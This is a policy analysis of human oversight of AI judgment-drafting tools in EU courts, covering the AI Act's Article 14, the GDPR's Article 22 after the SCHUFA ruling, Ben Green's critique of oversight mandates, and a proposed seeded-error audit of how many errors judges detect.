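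CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if it gets a positive response at this stage. The drafters then address comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a psychologist's objection to the testing clause may not affect the first published text.

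The draft's scope also repeats the mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, in any sector, so a court that buys a drafting assistant is not its main audience. A separate draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), could help such a court if it leads vendors to record how reviewers respond to the assistant's output.

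Relying on standards also has a political drawback. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry may capture the standard-setting process. The European Ombudsman has looked into a complaint about the transparency of that process. The complainant had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the responsible committee.

Until the standards are ready, national guidance fills part of the gap. Spain's guide to Article 14 lists 32 documents that can help demonstrate human oversight. Most are manuals, lists of requirements and governance plans. The only item specifically about automation bias is a set of manuals for the "forced error" mode. The list does not include the results of exercises in that mode, so an organisation could have every document on it without recording how many errors its reviewers caught.

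The guide's advice on logs is more useful. AESIA wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. For a draft judgment, this would mean keeping the original draft with the signed version so that an auditor could compare them.

### Could a weak safeguard be worse than none?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that an oversight duty can do harm if nobody verifies it. He says governments treat human oversight as the condition that makes a risky algorithm acceptable, although they have not established that people can do the job. If people can't, the policy reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and leaves its faults in place. Vendors and agencies can also avoid responsibility, because a named person approved each decision.

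Suppose a justice ministry buys a drafting tool that makes a serious error in one in ten drafts. When critics object, the ministry replies that a judge signs every judgment. When a faulty judgment comes to light, the judge gets the blame, although the vendor built the tool and the ministry set her caseload. The evidence gives Green's argument considerable support. Professionals in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one, so their oversight would have reassured people without protecting them much.

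Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency adopted the system.

The AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone, so it is not quite the kind of policy Green criticises. But it doesn't require the evidence he calls for either, so a court may start using a high-risk drafting tool without first measuring whether its judges catch the tool's errors.

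Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give two reasons for keeping a person involved that hold even if people are poor at catching errors. One is accountability. An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of liability does not deter it. The other is empathy. They describe a teacher who discovers that a failing student has an undiagnosed learning disability and changes how she assesses him, where a rigid system would have just recorded the low marks.

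These arguments are strongest in a courtroom. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. A judge hears both sides and gives reasons that the losing party can challenge on appeal. If a second AI system replaced the judge because it caught twice as many errors, the litigant would still lose a person who had to listen to him and answer for the result.

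Green could accept all of this, since it supports keeping the judge but not giving her a drafting tool. She was accountable before the tool arrived. If she signs reasons she has not examined, the litigant loses much of what the defenders value. It is also hard to blame her for missing an error she had no time to look for. Corrêa and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act only partly achieves these aims. One reason they give is that it lacks provisions on organisational oversight and on how long a person should spend overseeing a system.

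The two sides mainly disagree about what to do until there is evidence. Green would keep the tool out until the agency has shown that oversight works. A defender could reply that long delays also harm litigants, and that an accountable judge using an imperfect tool may serve them better than the same judge with a two-year backlog. Whether she would depends on how many errors the tool adds and how many she catches.

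### SCHUFA and decisions that rely on a machine

A court that complies with Article 14 may still breach the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union has made it less certain that a human signature takes a decision outside this rule.

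In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a person a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. According to the National Law Review, the Court rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

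The ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court read the article as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

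Laux and Ruschemeier argue that meeting the AI Act's oversight duties does not settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The Act governs how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises oversight. After SCHUFA, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the system's output determined the final decision, even if a person had full authority to reject that output.

Suppose a system recommends compensation amounts in small claims cases. The judge has had training, knows about automation bias and can change any figure, but she adopts the recommendation unchanged in 98 of 100 cases. The court may have complied with the AI Act, yet a litigant could argue that the recommendation was the real decision. The 98% figure would not prove this, because she might have reached the same amounts herself. Evidence that she signed most cases within a minute would make the argument much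 stronger.

It is uncertain whether the Court of Justice would extend SCHUFA this far. The case concerned a probability score that one company produced and another used, whereas a draft judgment contains reasons that a judge can examine. National law might also authorise the tool. Criminal cases generally fall under a separate directive. Data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant in a civil case would probably have to raise the point on appeal.

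### An audit that a court could run

An audit could directly measure how often judges catch errors, without establishing what they were aware of. Suppose a court handles 1,000 AI drafts a year, and a careful recheck of a sample suggests that 10% contain one serious error. If judges catch 80% of these errors, the court will issue about 20 faulty judgments a year. If they catch 60%, it will issue about 40. A court that could tolerate no more than 20 would set its target at 80%, and would have to justify that choice itself.

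The test drafts should come from closed cases, so that a planted error cannot harm anyone. A legal expert would first check that each draft was sound, then add one unambiguous error to some of them, such as citing a repealed provision as current law or misstating a holding. The other drafts should be left correct, to measure how often judges reject correct text. Judges would then review the drafts with their usual databases and time limits.

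The court would learn very little from a small test. In the table below, the judges pass if they catch more than 70% of the seeded errors. This threshold is halfway between 60% and 80%, so judges who catch 80% on average can do somewhat worse by chance and still pass. The probabilities in the table assume that each error is an independent trial.

| Seeded errors | Needed to pass | Chance that judges who catch 60% pass | Chance that judges who catch 80% fail |
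|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 71 | 1% | 1% |

With ten errors, nearly a third of good groups would fail. About 50 errors are enough to distinguish a group that detects 60% from one that detects 80%, with roughly a one in 20 chance of misjudging either. Comparing two groups takes more errors, because chance affects both results. To test whether showing source passages beside each claim raises detection from 60% to 80%, the court would need about 80 errors in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

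In practice, the errors are not fully independent, because careful judges will tend to catch more of them than hurried ones. If each judge reviews five seeded drafts and results for the same judge are mildly correlated (0.1), the court needs about 70 errors instead of 50, which 14 judges could cover. Adding 30 error-free drafts brings the total to 100. At four hours per review, the audit would take 400 hours, or almost 29 per judge. Courts that use the same tool could share the work, although Langer and colleagues' warning about differences between settings would apply.

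The choice of errors can change the result as much as the judges' skill. Suppose judges catch 95% of invented cases and 45% of misstated holdings. They would score 85% if invented cases made up 80% of the seeded errors, but 60% if they made up 30%. A court could therefore pass by seeding easy errors. To prevent this, courts should report a separate rate for each kind of error. That means seeding about 50 of each kind, or accepting a rougher estimate for some.

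Override logs, which record what judges change in drafts during ordinary work, would help show whether judges are as careful outside the test. A low rate of changes is hard to interpret alone, because the drafts may be good. But if a recheck finds serious errors in 10% of the original drafts and judges made substantive changes to only 2%, they have corrected at most a fifth of the faulty drafts. A higher rate would not prove that they changed the right passages.

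A timing log records how long a draft was open and which sources the judge opened. It is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that a review was good. Four minutes is too short to check 25 citations, but a judge who had the draft open for two hours may have spent part of that time on something else. If the court rewards judges for opening sources, some will click on every link without reading the cases.

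Judges who know they are being audited will probably be more careful than usual, so the measured rate is best treated as an upper estimate. The audit also would not show whether automation bias caused any misses, because it has no comparison group of judges who believe a human clerk wrote the drafts. Compliance with Article 14 arguably doesn't depend on the cause, because a missed error harms the litigant regardless of who the judge thought wrote the draft.

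A court would do better to run the audit itself than to wait for a regulator. Article 74 of the AI Act forbids enforcement authorities from interfering with judges' judicial work, and a record of how long each judge spends on each case could easily be used to pressure judges. The court could publish detection rates for its judges as a group and show individual results only to the judge concerned. If the group fell short of the target, the court could allow more time for each draft and repeat the test, or stop using the tool for the kinds of case in which judges missed the most errors.
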